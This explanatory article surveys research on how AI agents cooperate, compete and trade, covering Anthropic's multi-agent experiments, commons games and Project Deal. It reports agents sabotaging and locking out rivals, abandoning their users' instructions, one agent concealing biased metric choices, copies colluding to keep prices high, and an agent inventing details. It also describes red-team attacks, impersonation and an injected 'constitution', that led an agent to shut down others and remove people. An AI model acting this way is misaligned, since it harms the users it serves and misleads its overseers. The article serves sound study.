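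Each model went through 120 runs. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of them. According to the blog Hyrax, 61% of runs with Sonnet 4.6 and 60% with Opus 4.6, two older models, ended by force. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours, while the two oldest models left dozens of runs unresolved.

### What the truce figure leaves out

The Mythos models often locked their rivals out before making peace. Anthropic counted a run as a truce even when an agent had won by force, if it then restored the others' access and came to terms with them. The 98% therefore measures how reliably Mythos 5 ends a conflict, and is much weaker evidence of whether it avoids starting one. Anthropic warns that models that are better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better at coordinating, and can use force sooner.

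The terms of a truce could also be lopsided. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to a tournament that the best-performing version of the program would win. In one run, the Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be seen "metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents lost, accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions.

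Suppose, for illustration, that a program in the language a user asked for is worth 3 to that user, a working program in another language is worth 1, and a program that sabotage has made unusable is worth 0. Settling on any one language is then worth 5 in total across the three users. If the agents draw lots, each user can expect about 1.67. If they hold a contest that Rust has an 80% chance of winning and the other two languages each have a 10% chance of winning, the Rust user can expect 2.6 and the others 1.2 each. Both methods are Pareto improvements on fighting and have the same expected total. Nash welfare, which multiplies the users' expected payoffs, is higher for the draw, at about 4.6 compared with 3.7 for the contest.

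None of the users agreed to a contest either. They might have preferred to keep a separate copy in each language, or one of them might have had the authority to decide for all three. If the agents stop fighting without telling their users, the users may not know that they disagree.

### What clearer instructions would have fixed

The conflict came from the instructions, and a manager would have removed the reason for it by picking one language or giving each agent its own copy of the program. Anthropic describes a similar job with a single target language in *How Anthropic runs large-scale code migrations with Claude Code*. Mike Krieger, who co-leads the company's Anthropic Labs division, used hundreds of agents to turn a Python project into 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend. The work had to pass eight checkpoints and three rounds of critical review, and a final check compared the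 output of every command with the Python original's.

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, reports another success with a shared goal. He had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can carry out. The agents produced 100,000 lines of code over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of about $20,000, and the compiler could compile the Linux kernel for three types of processor. Both accounts come from the company that sells the agents, and neither is a controlled experiment, but they show that large groups of Claude agents can share a codebase when they have a common goal.

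All the models received the same contradictory orders, yet their runs ended very differently, so the instructions do not explain the sabotage. Much of the difference must come from the models. A good agent in this position would consider that the other agents might have their own orders, ask about them, look for an arrangement that suited everyone, and stop if it couldn't find one. Most of this is cooperative skill, but stopping is closer to ordinary alignment, since a user who wants a program in Rust presumably doesn't want an agent to attack other agents to get it.

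A standing order to leave other people's work alone and report any clash might have prevented much of the damage. The experiment did not compare runs with and without such an order, so the size of the effect is unknown. Such orders are also harder to rely on when agents serve different companies. One employer can tell all its agents which language to use, but nobody can do that for the agents of three firms that share a system and don't know each other's plans.

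### A game built by up to 80 agents

In another experiment, Anthropic did vary the instructions. It asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. The agents had 12 hours, a shared forum and a shared codebase. Anthropic told some groups only to form teams and work together. It also told others which teams to form, such as programming, artistic direction and play-testing. In a third version, one agent acted as chief executive and gave out assignments.

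The instructions made little difference, and all the games were bad. They ran at speeds that didn't suit people, had confusing screens, and were very hard to learn. Anthropic attributes this partly to the models' poor taste in games, which better teamwork alone would not fix. Krieger's agents also had a finished program to check their work against, while these groups had no existing game to compare theirs with.

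The models did differ in how they worked together. Anthropic tracked the share of proposed changes that made it into the main version of the game, and how much the agents worked on each other's files. For each file an agent worked on, Anthropic calculated the proportion that other agents had written, then averaged these proportions, giving more weight to files the agent had written more of. An agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another, with other agents writing the rest, would score 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.18. An agent that shared no files with others would score 0.

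Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents worked on the same files but coordinated too little. In groups of 80, they proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively, which often conflicted, and abandoned most of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files, which meant giving up most of the possible benefits of working together. Only Sonnet 5, the newest of the models, combined a high acceptance rate with a fair amount of shared work.

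Copies of one model also tend to make the same choices. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate lines of work the same name. In a different test, Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs on a system with limited capacity. The agents had no other way to coordinate, so they flooded the system by checking for an opening 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests.

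Acting alike could help agents cooperate. If both players in the prisoner's dilemma always make the same choice, they either both cooperate and get 3 each or both defect and get 1 each, so both prefer cooperating. But when Anthropic had agents play the game repeatedly and let them talk, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time. In a pricing game, copies of Claude did cooperate, by keeping prices high at the customers' expense.

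### Facts that only one member knows

A group can also fail because it doesn't use what its members know. Psychologists study this with "hidden profile" tasks, in which the facts everyone knows favor the wrong answer and the facts only one person knows favor the right one. Suppose four people must choose between two job candidates, Ann and Ben. All four know the same three good things about Ann, and each knows a different good thing about Ben. Everyone starts out preferring Ann, with three reasons for her and one for Ben, although the group as a whole has four reasons to choose Ben.

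Anthropic gave groups of four agents tasks of this kind, including choices between job candidates, investments and properties. Each group discussed the options and voted, and each model went through 400 such decisions. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the right option about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so 17–36% of the time, worse than tossing a coin. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so the models could judge the evidence once they had it. The difficulty was in bringing the evidence into the discussion and getting the group to give it weight. Human groups have the same trouble when members don't mention what only they know, or don't insist on it once the others seem to agree.

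A further test required skepticism instead. One agent had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four sources, one of which often lied. Nobody told the agent that a source might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so it could notice contradictions. As that source lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy in choosing routes fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

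An agent that trusts a lone voice more will do better in the group decisions, but may do worse when the lone voice is a liar. General advice to be more sceptical, or more open-minded, would therefore improve one result and worsen the other. People manage this partly through institutions. A person with a reputation has something to lose by lying, and a court can listen to a single witness while giving less weight to one who stands to gain. Anthropic's agents had no such support. The company thinks the models already understand in the abstract that a consensus can be wrong, but don't act on it unless prompted. Requiring each agent to list the facts only it knows before the group votes might help, but Anthropic reports no test of such a rule.

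### 266 flaws and 21

The most striking gain in Anthropic's experiments came from a search for security flaws. The company gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to search 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were new and real. With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws, while agents of the same model that worked independently, each on its own part of the code, found 21.

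The two totals come from unequal searches. The group processed about 27 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), compared with 6.5 million for the independent agents. The group could also search anywhere, while the independent agents were told to concentrate on each project's core directories. About half of the flaws the group found were outside those directories.

A rough adjustment makes the gap much smaller. The group found flaws at a fairly steady rate, so it would have found about 64 (266 × 6.5/27) after 6.5 million tokens. If half of those were in the core directories, the group would have found 32 there, compared with 21 for the other method. This somewhat understates the group's efficiency in those directories, because it spent some of its tokens elsewhere. Anthropic concludes that, within the core directories, the two methods needed a similar number of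 tokens per flaw.

In an earlier Anthropic analysis of agents searching the web for hard-to-find information, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in results. That analysis used older Claude models and a different task, but it makes a large budget a plausible reason for a large total. A fairer test would give both sides the same number of tokens and the same freedom to choose where to look.

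The group's agents made some use of their freedom, building their own tools and coming to specialize in particular kinds of flaw. Of the 275 flaws found in total, only 12 were found by both the group and the independent agents. Anthropic calls the two methods largely complementary, but the group alone found 254 flaws and the independent agents alone found 9.

This kind of work also requires little cooperation, because one agent missing a flaw does not hinder another's search. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, accepts that the results are similar once tokens are taken into account, but expects coordination to matter more in real attacks. Anderson notes that many agents can act before defenders respond, and that one agent can tell another what to look for. Whether people benefit depends on who gets the findings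 first, since a maintainer can use a list of flaws to make software safer for its users, but a criminal can use it to break in.

### When a team beats a single agent

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), from Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared single agents with teams that had the same tools, prompts and computing budget. Anthropic's search for flaws did not make this comparison. The study tested four kinds of team. In the first, the members worked separately and the system joined their answers. In the second, a coordinator directed the members. In the third, the members debated as equals. The fourth combined a coordinator with debate.

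The first version of the study, in December 2025, covered 180 configurations, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The current version covers 260 and adds two sets of software tasks. The table shows the single agents' average success rate on each set of tasks, and how far above or below that average the best and worst kinds of team scored.

| Task | Single agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
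|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software faults | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

In the best result, the success rate in financial analysis rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. This work divides easily because one agent can study a company's official filings while another reads news about it, and a coordinator can then combine what they find. The Minecraft tasks do not divide this way because each step changes the materials available for the next. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to the recipe, another to checking the materials and a third to the crafting. Only the third agent did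 useful work, and the messages among the three used up tokens that the team needed for reasoning.

Of the tasks Kim and colleagues tested, those involving software faults are the closest match to a shared software project. Every kind of team did slightly worse on them than a single agent, though the smallest differences may be due to chance, since they used only 20 of these problems. Their best-supported finding is that teams rarely help once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, because there is less left to gain and coordination still takes as much work. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. If the threshold holds for newer ones, teams will be worth using on fewer tasks as single agents improve.

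The study's widely repeated figure of 17.2 estimates the extra computing work that coordination failures cause. It is easy to misread as a measure of errors, and The Decoder wrote that errors compound up to 17 times faster when agents do not share information. The share of tasks that teams got wrong was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of single agents.

The agents in each team had the same goal, so these losses came from miscoordination rather than conflict. Preventing them is mostly up to the designer. Kim and colleagues found that a few measurable features of a task and a model were enough to pick the best arrangement in 87% of new configurations. A designer who gives a step-by-step job to a single agent avoids the problem without making any agent more cooperative.

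### Two weeks with six agents

Controlled tests leave out much of what agents encounter in ordinary use, such as requests from strangers. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) had twenty AI researchers spend two weeks trying to make six agents fail. Each agent had an owner, a memory, an email account, access to a chat server and wide control over its own virtual machine. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Because the researchers were looking for failures, their cases show what can go wrong but not how often it does.

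Better instructions alone would have prevented some of the failures. A researcher told two agents, Ash and Flux, to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a further question. They continued for at least nine days and designed an unrequested set of rules for coordinating agents. The exchange used about 60,000 tokens, a tiny fraction of what the search for software flaws used, but it could have continued indefinitely because the instruction gave no end date.

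Two other agents, Doug and Mira, worked together well. Doug had learned to download research papers, and a researcher asked it to teach Mira. The first instructions failed because Mira had no web browser and the website blocked its computer as a suspected robot. Mira reported exactly what had gone wrong, Doug stopped assuming that their computers were alike, and they found another address that worked. Later, a researcher asked each of them to move a file, and Mira obeyed but Doug refused. When they discussed the request, Doug warned that the researcher was probing their systems, and Mira adopted a more cautious policy and asked their owner for guidance.

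Agreement between the same two agents was less useful on another occasion. A researcher emailed them, claiming to be their owner and to have lost control of the owner's chat account to an impostor. Both agents refused to believe it. They checked by asking the chat account, which an impostor would have controlled if the story had been true, and then congratulated each other. Two agents that each make a mistake 10% of the time will both be wrong only 1% of the time if they check independently, but if they rely on the same faulty check, they can both be wrong 10% of the time, as often as one agent alone.

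Shapira and colleagues distinguish failures that better engineering could fix from those that may require a different design. In one test, an agent obeyed a stranger who had changed his display name to its owner's. Checking the account's permanent ID number would prevent this on a single chat service. A deeper problem is that a language model receives instructions and other text in the same stream, so it can't reliably tell an instruction from a document that merely contains one. The agents also had no dependable record of whom they served and who else their actions might affect, and they tended to satisfy whoever was most insistent. Without such a record, even an agent skilled at negotiating could bargain for the wrong person.

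Agents that pass on advice can also spread an attack. A researcher persuaded Ash to adopt a "constitution" for the chat server, stored in a document that the researcher could still edit. The researcher then added rules, and Ash followed them, trying to get other agents to shut down and removing people from the server. Ash also sent the document to another agent without being asked, much as Doug had shared its warning with Mira.

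Anderson sees a similar tension in how companies train agents. Training them to take orders from a coordinating agent may make them too willing to follow a group, as when OpenAI's agents used a hidden message board to coordinate an attack. But if they are trained to resist exploitation, they may stick to their own task too rigidly, as the agents with three languages did. Companies would have to test for both faults together, because training that reduces one could worsen the other.

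## Agents sharing a limited resource

The agents that flooded Anthropic's job queue with requests faced the problem of the commons. When many people draw on a resource that none of them controls, such as a pasture or a fishery, each gets the full benefit of taking more but bears only part of the damage. The resource can run out even though they would all have been better off if everyone had taken less.

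*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) turned this problem into GovSim, a test for language models. In its fishing task, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, see what the others took, and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses for good. A run lasts at most 12 months.

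If the lake holds *h* tons and the agents catch *x* in total, next month's stock is 2(*h* − *x*) or 100, whichever is smaller. The stock therefore does not shrink if the agents take no more than half of it. The table shows the stock at the start of each month under three patterns of fishing.

| Month | All five take 10 | All five take 12 | One takes 12, four take 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
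| 2 | 100 | 80 | 96 |
| 3 | 100 | 40 | 88 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 72 |
| 5 | 100 | 0 | 40 |
| 6 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

If each of the five agents catches 10 tons a month, they can keep fishing indefinitely, and each gets 120 tons a year. If each tries to catch 12 tons a month, they want 60 tons in the third month but find only 40, so each ends up with 32 tons in total. Even if only one agent takes 12 tons while the others take 10, the lake is empty in the fifth month. If the agents split the last 40 tons in proportion to what they wanted, the greedy agent ends up with about 57 tons, less than half of what it would have caught in a year if all five had kept to 10 tons a month.

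A selfish agent that thinks ahead should therefore hold back too, if it expects the others to do the same. If it expects them to empty the lake this month, it gains nothing by leaving fish behind. In this respect the task resembles the stag hunt as much as the prisoner's dilemma, and it tests foresight and trust more than generosity.

### What the models of 2024 did

Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models on the fishery and on two tasks with the same arithmetic, in which shepherds share a pasture and factories share a river. Each model played each task five times, and all five agents in a run used the same model. These are some of the results, averaged over the three tasks:

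| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months survived | Average gain per agent (out of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 9.3 | 66.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 46.7% | 6.9 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.0% | 6.6 | 62.4 |
| Qwen-110B | 20.0% | 4.5 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4 | 6.7% | 3.9 | 31.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0% | 1.1 | 20.3 |

The best model kept the resource going in only 8 of 15 runs. Each agent gains 20 if the group takes everything in the first month, as several of the smaller models did.

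Monthly discussions helped the agents avoid overusing the resource. When Piatti and colleagues removed the discussions for the four most successful models, overuse rose by 22%. More than half of the agents' remarks were negotiation, and in most conversations they agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable level.

Piatti and colleagues also tested "universalization", an idea from moral philosophy that means judging an action by asking what would happen if everybody did it. They gave each agent a sentence stating the sustainable limit and warning that the stock would shrink if everyone took more. Average survival rose by four months, and each agent gained 29 more units. But the sentence also gave the agents a limit they would otherwise have had to calculate. *Theory of Scene* (2026), a later study that uses the same game, leaves the sentence out because it supplies the reasoning that a method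 of coordination should produce.

Many of these groups probably failed because their members could not calculate how their catches would affect the resource, whatever their attitude to one another. In a separate quiz, Piatti and colleagues asked the models to choose a catch with no group involved, and even the best model chose a sustainable one only about 30% of the time. Scores on this quiz accounted for 92% of the variation among models in how long the resource lasted.

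The successful groups were also fragile. In one experiment, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a routine before a newcomer joined with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and the average gain fell by almost half. In one of the better runs, the newcomer took a large catch at first, then cut back after discussions with the group. But the newcomer had no more power than the other agents. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) points out that all GovSim agents have the same role and the same right to take from the pool, while people who share a resource often don't.

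### Newer models and a shrinking lake

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, on a version of the fishery where each agent needs 7 tons a month and starves if its catch and savings can't cover that. Surviving in a 100-ton lake should be easy, because five agents need 35 tons a month and can safely take 50. Of 40 runs, 29 lasted all 12 months, and in 21 of those nobody starved.

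Newer models probably manage a shared resource better than those of 2024, but it is hard to say by how much. Rehm found a survival rate of 72.5% across eight models, while the best single model in 2024 reached 53.3%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Rehm used only the fishery, where the 2024 models had done better than on the pasture or the river, and counted a run as surviving even if only one agent was left. When agents starve, there is also less fishing, which makes the lake more likely to last. In nearly half of the runs, the newer models still failed to feed five agents from a lake that could feed seven.

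In other runs, the agents could write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. No agents starved in 30 of these 40 runs, compared with 21 of 40 when agents couldn't make laws. The difference may be due to chance, because it was not statistically significant after Rehm corrected for making six such comparisons.

Laws did almost nothing when the lake shrank to 56 tons, which can sustain a catch of only 28 tons, and only 1 of 40 runs avoided starvation. Letting the models reason at length before acting raised this to 11 of 40, as did starting the community with a treasury of 100 units. In all 11 successes with longer reasoning, the group had expelled members to reduce the number it had to feed. With the treasury, 10 of the 11 successful groups kept all five members. Both methods get the same score on Rehm's measure because it counts only starvation, though the two results would not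 be equally good if the agents stood for households.

### Paying into a common fund

A group can also fail because nobody contributes to something that would benefit all of them. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, studied this in a game called SanctSim, which they adapted from an experiment with people. Seven copies of a model play 15 rounds. In each round, every agent gets 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common fund. The experimenters multiply the fund by 1.6 and divide it equally among the members, so an agent that contributes *c* ends up with

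(20 − *c*) + 1.6*C*/*n*

where *C* is the group's total contribution and *n* is its size. With seven members, a contributed token adds 1.6 to the group's wealth but returns only 0.23 to the contributor. If everybody contributes everything, each gets 32 tokens. If nobody does, each keeps 20.

Before contributing, each agent chooses between two groups. Only one group lets members reward or punish one another, using tokens from a second allowance of 20. Each token spent on a reward gives the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on punishment takes 3 from the target. Including the second allowance, each agent receives 52 tokens a round if everyone cooperates fully and 40 if everyone free-rides.

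The table counts an agent as free-riding in any round in which it contributes 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Average contribution | Free-riding | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
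| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

The last five rows show reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. All five contributed less than any of the four conventional models. People in the original experiment contributed 18.3 tokens on average, close to Llama's figure. But they relied mainly on punishment, whereas all the models preferred rewards.

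The earnings column shows that the size of contributions is a poor measure of success if the aim is joint welfare. GPT-4o contributed five tokens fewer than Llama but earned the most, because its agents hardly ever punished each other. Each punishment destroys four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the target. Without punishment, GPT-4o mini's contributions would have brought in about 49 tokens a round rather than 41. At high effort, o3-mini contributed more than at low effort but punished so much that its agents earned less than if they had all contributed nothing.

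### Whether capability brings cooperation

SanctSim supports the view that cooperation doesn't come automatically with better reasoning. It is weaker evidence that reasoning makes models selfish. The reasoning models also differed from the others in size and training, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues did not compare a single model with its reasoning switched on and off. Their closest test varied o3-mini's reasoning effort, and its contributions rose with more reasoning. They could afford only one run each for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort. The prompts also gave the agents no goal, so a model that treated the game as maximising its own tokens was right to contribute nothing.

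*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) removed that ambiguity. Ten copies of a model work on tasks that each need four pieces of information spread across the group. Agents can send a piece without penalty and keep a copy, and each is told to maximise the group's total revenue. A simple program that always asks for the pieces it needs, sends the pieces others request and submits completed tasks finishes about 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

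To find out why models fell short of this, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. When software makes all the requests, success depends mainly on whether the agents answer. When software answers all the requests, success depends on whether the agents ask for the right pieces and submit finished work. The figures are percentages of the program's result.

| Model | Normal play | Software makes requests | Software answers them |
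|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |

OpenAI's o3 could do the work but withheld information, while Gemini 2.5 Flash shared readily but did the work badly. These problems need different remedies. Step-by-step instructions roughly doubled the output of models that lacked competence, and a small bonus for sharing helped models that withheld information. The distinction between the two problems isn't perfect. In normal play, o3-mini answered about 95% of requests, but its groups did far worse when software made the requests. The software asked every holder of every missing piece in every round, and so many messages may have changed how the agents behaved.

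Yadav and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.16) between the models' general ability and their groups' results. But they tested only eight models, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The study shows that a capable model can cooperate badly, but it doesn't rule out that more capable models usually cooperate better.

More recent models show no sign that willingness to cooperate improves by itself. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on dilemmas played only once, including the prisoner's dilemma and a small public-goods game. All six defected throughout, with or without reasoning. They cooperated far more when the rules let them sign contracts or hand their decisions to a mediator, and they mostly gave self-interested reasons for doing so. The models seem to have the skill to cooperate but not much disposition to do so.

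*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) reads this literature as showing that stronger reasoning does not reliably produce cooperation. That reading is fair, but better reasoning should still help with miscoordination, such as when a group can't work out how much fish to leave. It may not help with conflict, where each member gains by giving less.

### Measuring skill across many situations

A single game says little about how an agent will behave in another. The Concordia contest, held in 2024, was an attempt to measure cooperation more generally. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, define cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve goals that bring mutual gains, in many environments and with many kinds of partner. The contest had five families of scenario, all in text, with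 a program called a game master that narrated events and worked out the results:

- friends choose which pub to visit, although they have different favourites and a pub may unexpectedly close;
- merchants haggle over the price of fruit;
- workers decide whether to strike, which raises wages only if enough of them join in;
- the elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders and have to satisfy their own villagers;
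- contestants on a reality show play small games such as the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, with time to talk beforehand.

Entrants practised on public scenarios, but their final scores came from 14 scenarios they had not seen, with unfamiliar partners. In "visitor" mode, one copy of the agent joined a group that already had its own way of behaving. If the group always meets at the same pub, for example, the agent has to find this out and go along with it. In "resident" mode, copies of the agent formed the majority and had to keep cooperating with each other when a few outsiders joined, some of whom might exploit them.

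Different scenarios pay out different amounts, so the organisers rescaled each result:

(result − lowest possible)/(highest possible − lowest possible)

An agent that earned 6 in a scenario where results could range from 2 to 12 would score 0.4. The agents were ranked by Elo rating, as in chess, which measures how an agent does relative to the other entrants. Several other ranking methods gave the same top three.

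Twenty-five teams submitted agents. The average score was 0.426, and only five agents significantly outperformed a simple baseline that the organisers called the rational agent. Scores fell by 10 to 20 percentage points in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Persuasion most distinguished the best agents from the baseline, which is a problem for a measure of cooperation because manipulators need the same ability. In *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, the Cooperative AI Foundation asks researchers for measures that distinguish desirable uses of such abilities from undesirable ones.

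The scores are weak evidence about today's systems. Every team had to use Gemma 2, a small Google model with 9 billion parameters, and could write only the code around it. This kept the contest fair for teams with less money, but it greatly limited what any agent could do. Several entrants also reported much higher scores in practice runs than in the final, which suggests that they had fitted their agents too closely to the public scenarios. The contest's design, particularly its use of unseen scenarios and unfamiliar partners, is likely to be more useful than its results.

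### What these tests can miss

The prisoner's dilemma and the tragedy of the commons appear in many textbooks, and GovSim's code has been public since 2024, so a model may recognise the game and give an answer from its training data. In SanctSim, agents that defected more over time justified 36% of their contribution decisions with ideas such as the Nash equilibrium, the standard textbook solution, compared with 4% among agents that grew more cooperative. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues retold the game as a story about a community project, o1-mini's free-riding fell from 69% to 46%, although they ran this version only once. A task that doesn't look like a game would be a better test of how an agent will treat a real shared budget.

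The payoffs are also imaginary, so nobody goes hungry when the lake is empty and no principal loses money when an agent keeps its tokens. A model could be generous because it gives up nothing real, or ruthless because it harms no one, so it isn't clear whether the results overstate or understate how cooperative it would be when the stakes are real. Behaviour can also depend heavily on wording. In one of Rehm's experiments, adding a single sentence raised the rate at which agents voted for their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. A score therefore describes a model with a particular prompt, and may not apply when a company deploys the same model with different instructions.

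Generous behaviour is easy to mistake for skill, especially when all the players are copies of one model, as in GovSim's basic task and SanctSim. Seven agents that always give everything would each earn the maximum of 32 tokens from the common fund, and so would seven agents that had worked out how to keep each other contributing. The difference appears when one of these agents plays with selfish strangers, as in the prisoner's dilemma. An unconditional giver among six free-riders gets 4.6 tokens, while each free-rider gets 24.6.

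Changing the payoffs can also show whether an agent is skilled at cooperating or has only learned to give. Llama contributed about 18.7 of its 20 tokens whether the multiplier was 1.2, 1.6 or 2.5, which looks more like a fixed habit than a judgement about the game. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues did not try a multiplier below 1, where contributing reduces the group's total. At 0.8, for example, seven agents that gave everything would each end with 16 tokens instead of the 20 they started with. A skilled agent would keep its tokens and advise the others to do the same, while one that had only learned to give would still contribute and make the group poorer.

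## Agents that buy and sell for people

The games in the last section had imaginary payoffs. Trade is a more direct test of whether agents can make people wealthier, because a sale between two willing people normally leaves both better off. Many such sales never happen because arranging them takes too long. Suppose a folding bike is worth $20 to its owner and $70 to a stranger across town, so a sale would create $50 of value. If each person has to spend an hour on advertising, searching, haggling and the handover, and values that hour at $30, the sale would take $60 of their time, more than it creates. If agents do everything except a ten-minute handover, that cost falls to $10, and the two people are $40 better off together.

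Economists call the costs of finding, negotiating and enforcing a deal transaction costs.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports on a week-long market in which copies of Claude traded the real belongings of 69 employees in its San Francisco office. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. Each person had $100 to spend, which Anthropic later paid as a gift card, adjusted for what they had earned and spent. The agents then posted items and haggled in a Slack channel. They had no set procedure and could not consult the people they represented.

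Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel, only one of which was real. Two versions used only Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person had an equal chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants saw and rated the results of all four versions before they learned that one of the all-Opus versions was the real one.

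In that version, the agents made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, worth just over $4,000. Participants rated the deals about 4 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7 where either end meant a deal was unfair to one party. Most said they would take part again, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. Some results were odd. One man's agent bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned. Two agents arranged for one employee to spend a day with another's dog, after a long exchange in which an agent invented details about moving into a new home.

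The $4,000 is the total amount spent, not the gain from trade. If a buyer values a lamp at $30 and the seller values it at $10, the sale creates $20 of value whether the price is $12 or $28. Anthropic didn't run a version in which the employees haggled for themselves, so the experiment can't show how much of the trade was due to the agents and how much to the company organising a swap and handing out money. The participants were volunteers who worked together and knew they would meet to exchange the goods, which removed most of the risk of fraud.

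### What a stronger agent was worth

In the two mixed versions, Anthropic could compare people who had Opus with people who had Haiku. The last column of the table gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two models were equally good.

| Measure | Advantage of Opus | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.1% |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | 3% |
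| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | 1.5% |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 points higher | 5.7% |
| Satisfaction with a deal (1 to 7) | 0.22 points higher | 38% |

The average price was about $20, so a better agent changed the price by roughly an eighth. In the most striking case, the same seller sold the same broken bike to the same buyer for $65 with an Opus agent and $38 with a Haiku agent.

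A better price for one person is a worse price for another, so these price differences leave joint welfare unchanged. The additional deals could raise it, since the average participant took part in only about 5.4 deals in the real market. But Opus agents may have won some deals that Haiku agents would otherwise have made.

People could therefore end up paying for better agents without being better off as a group. Suppose a stronger agent costs $1 more per deal and shifts the price by $2.50 in its owner's favour when the other side has a weaker one. If only one side pays for the stronger agent, that side gains $1.50 and the other loses $2.50. If both sides pay, the price returns to its original level and each is $1 worse off. Each side does better by paying, whether or not the other pays, so this is a prisoner's dilemma unless the stronger agents also find deals that the weaker ones would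 miss.

Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Fairness ratings were almost identical, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. But 28 people are too few to establish this. Even if 70% of people truly preferred their Opus results, a sample this size would show a statistically significant preference only about half the time.

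Still, these participants were unusually well placed to notice, because they could compare the results. An ordinary customer who gets $38 for a bike never learns that another agent would have got $65. Many people would probably not find out that they needed a better agent, and competition between companies that sell agents would do little to help them.

Instructions mattered less than the choice of model. Some people asked for a friendly negotiator, and others told their agent to start with very low offers. Sellers who wanted an aggressive agent got about $6 more per item, but they had also stated much higher asking prices in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for those asking prices, the difference was about $1 and could easily have been due to chance. Buyers who wanted an aggressive agent didn't pay less either.

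### Choosing among 300 businesses

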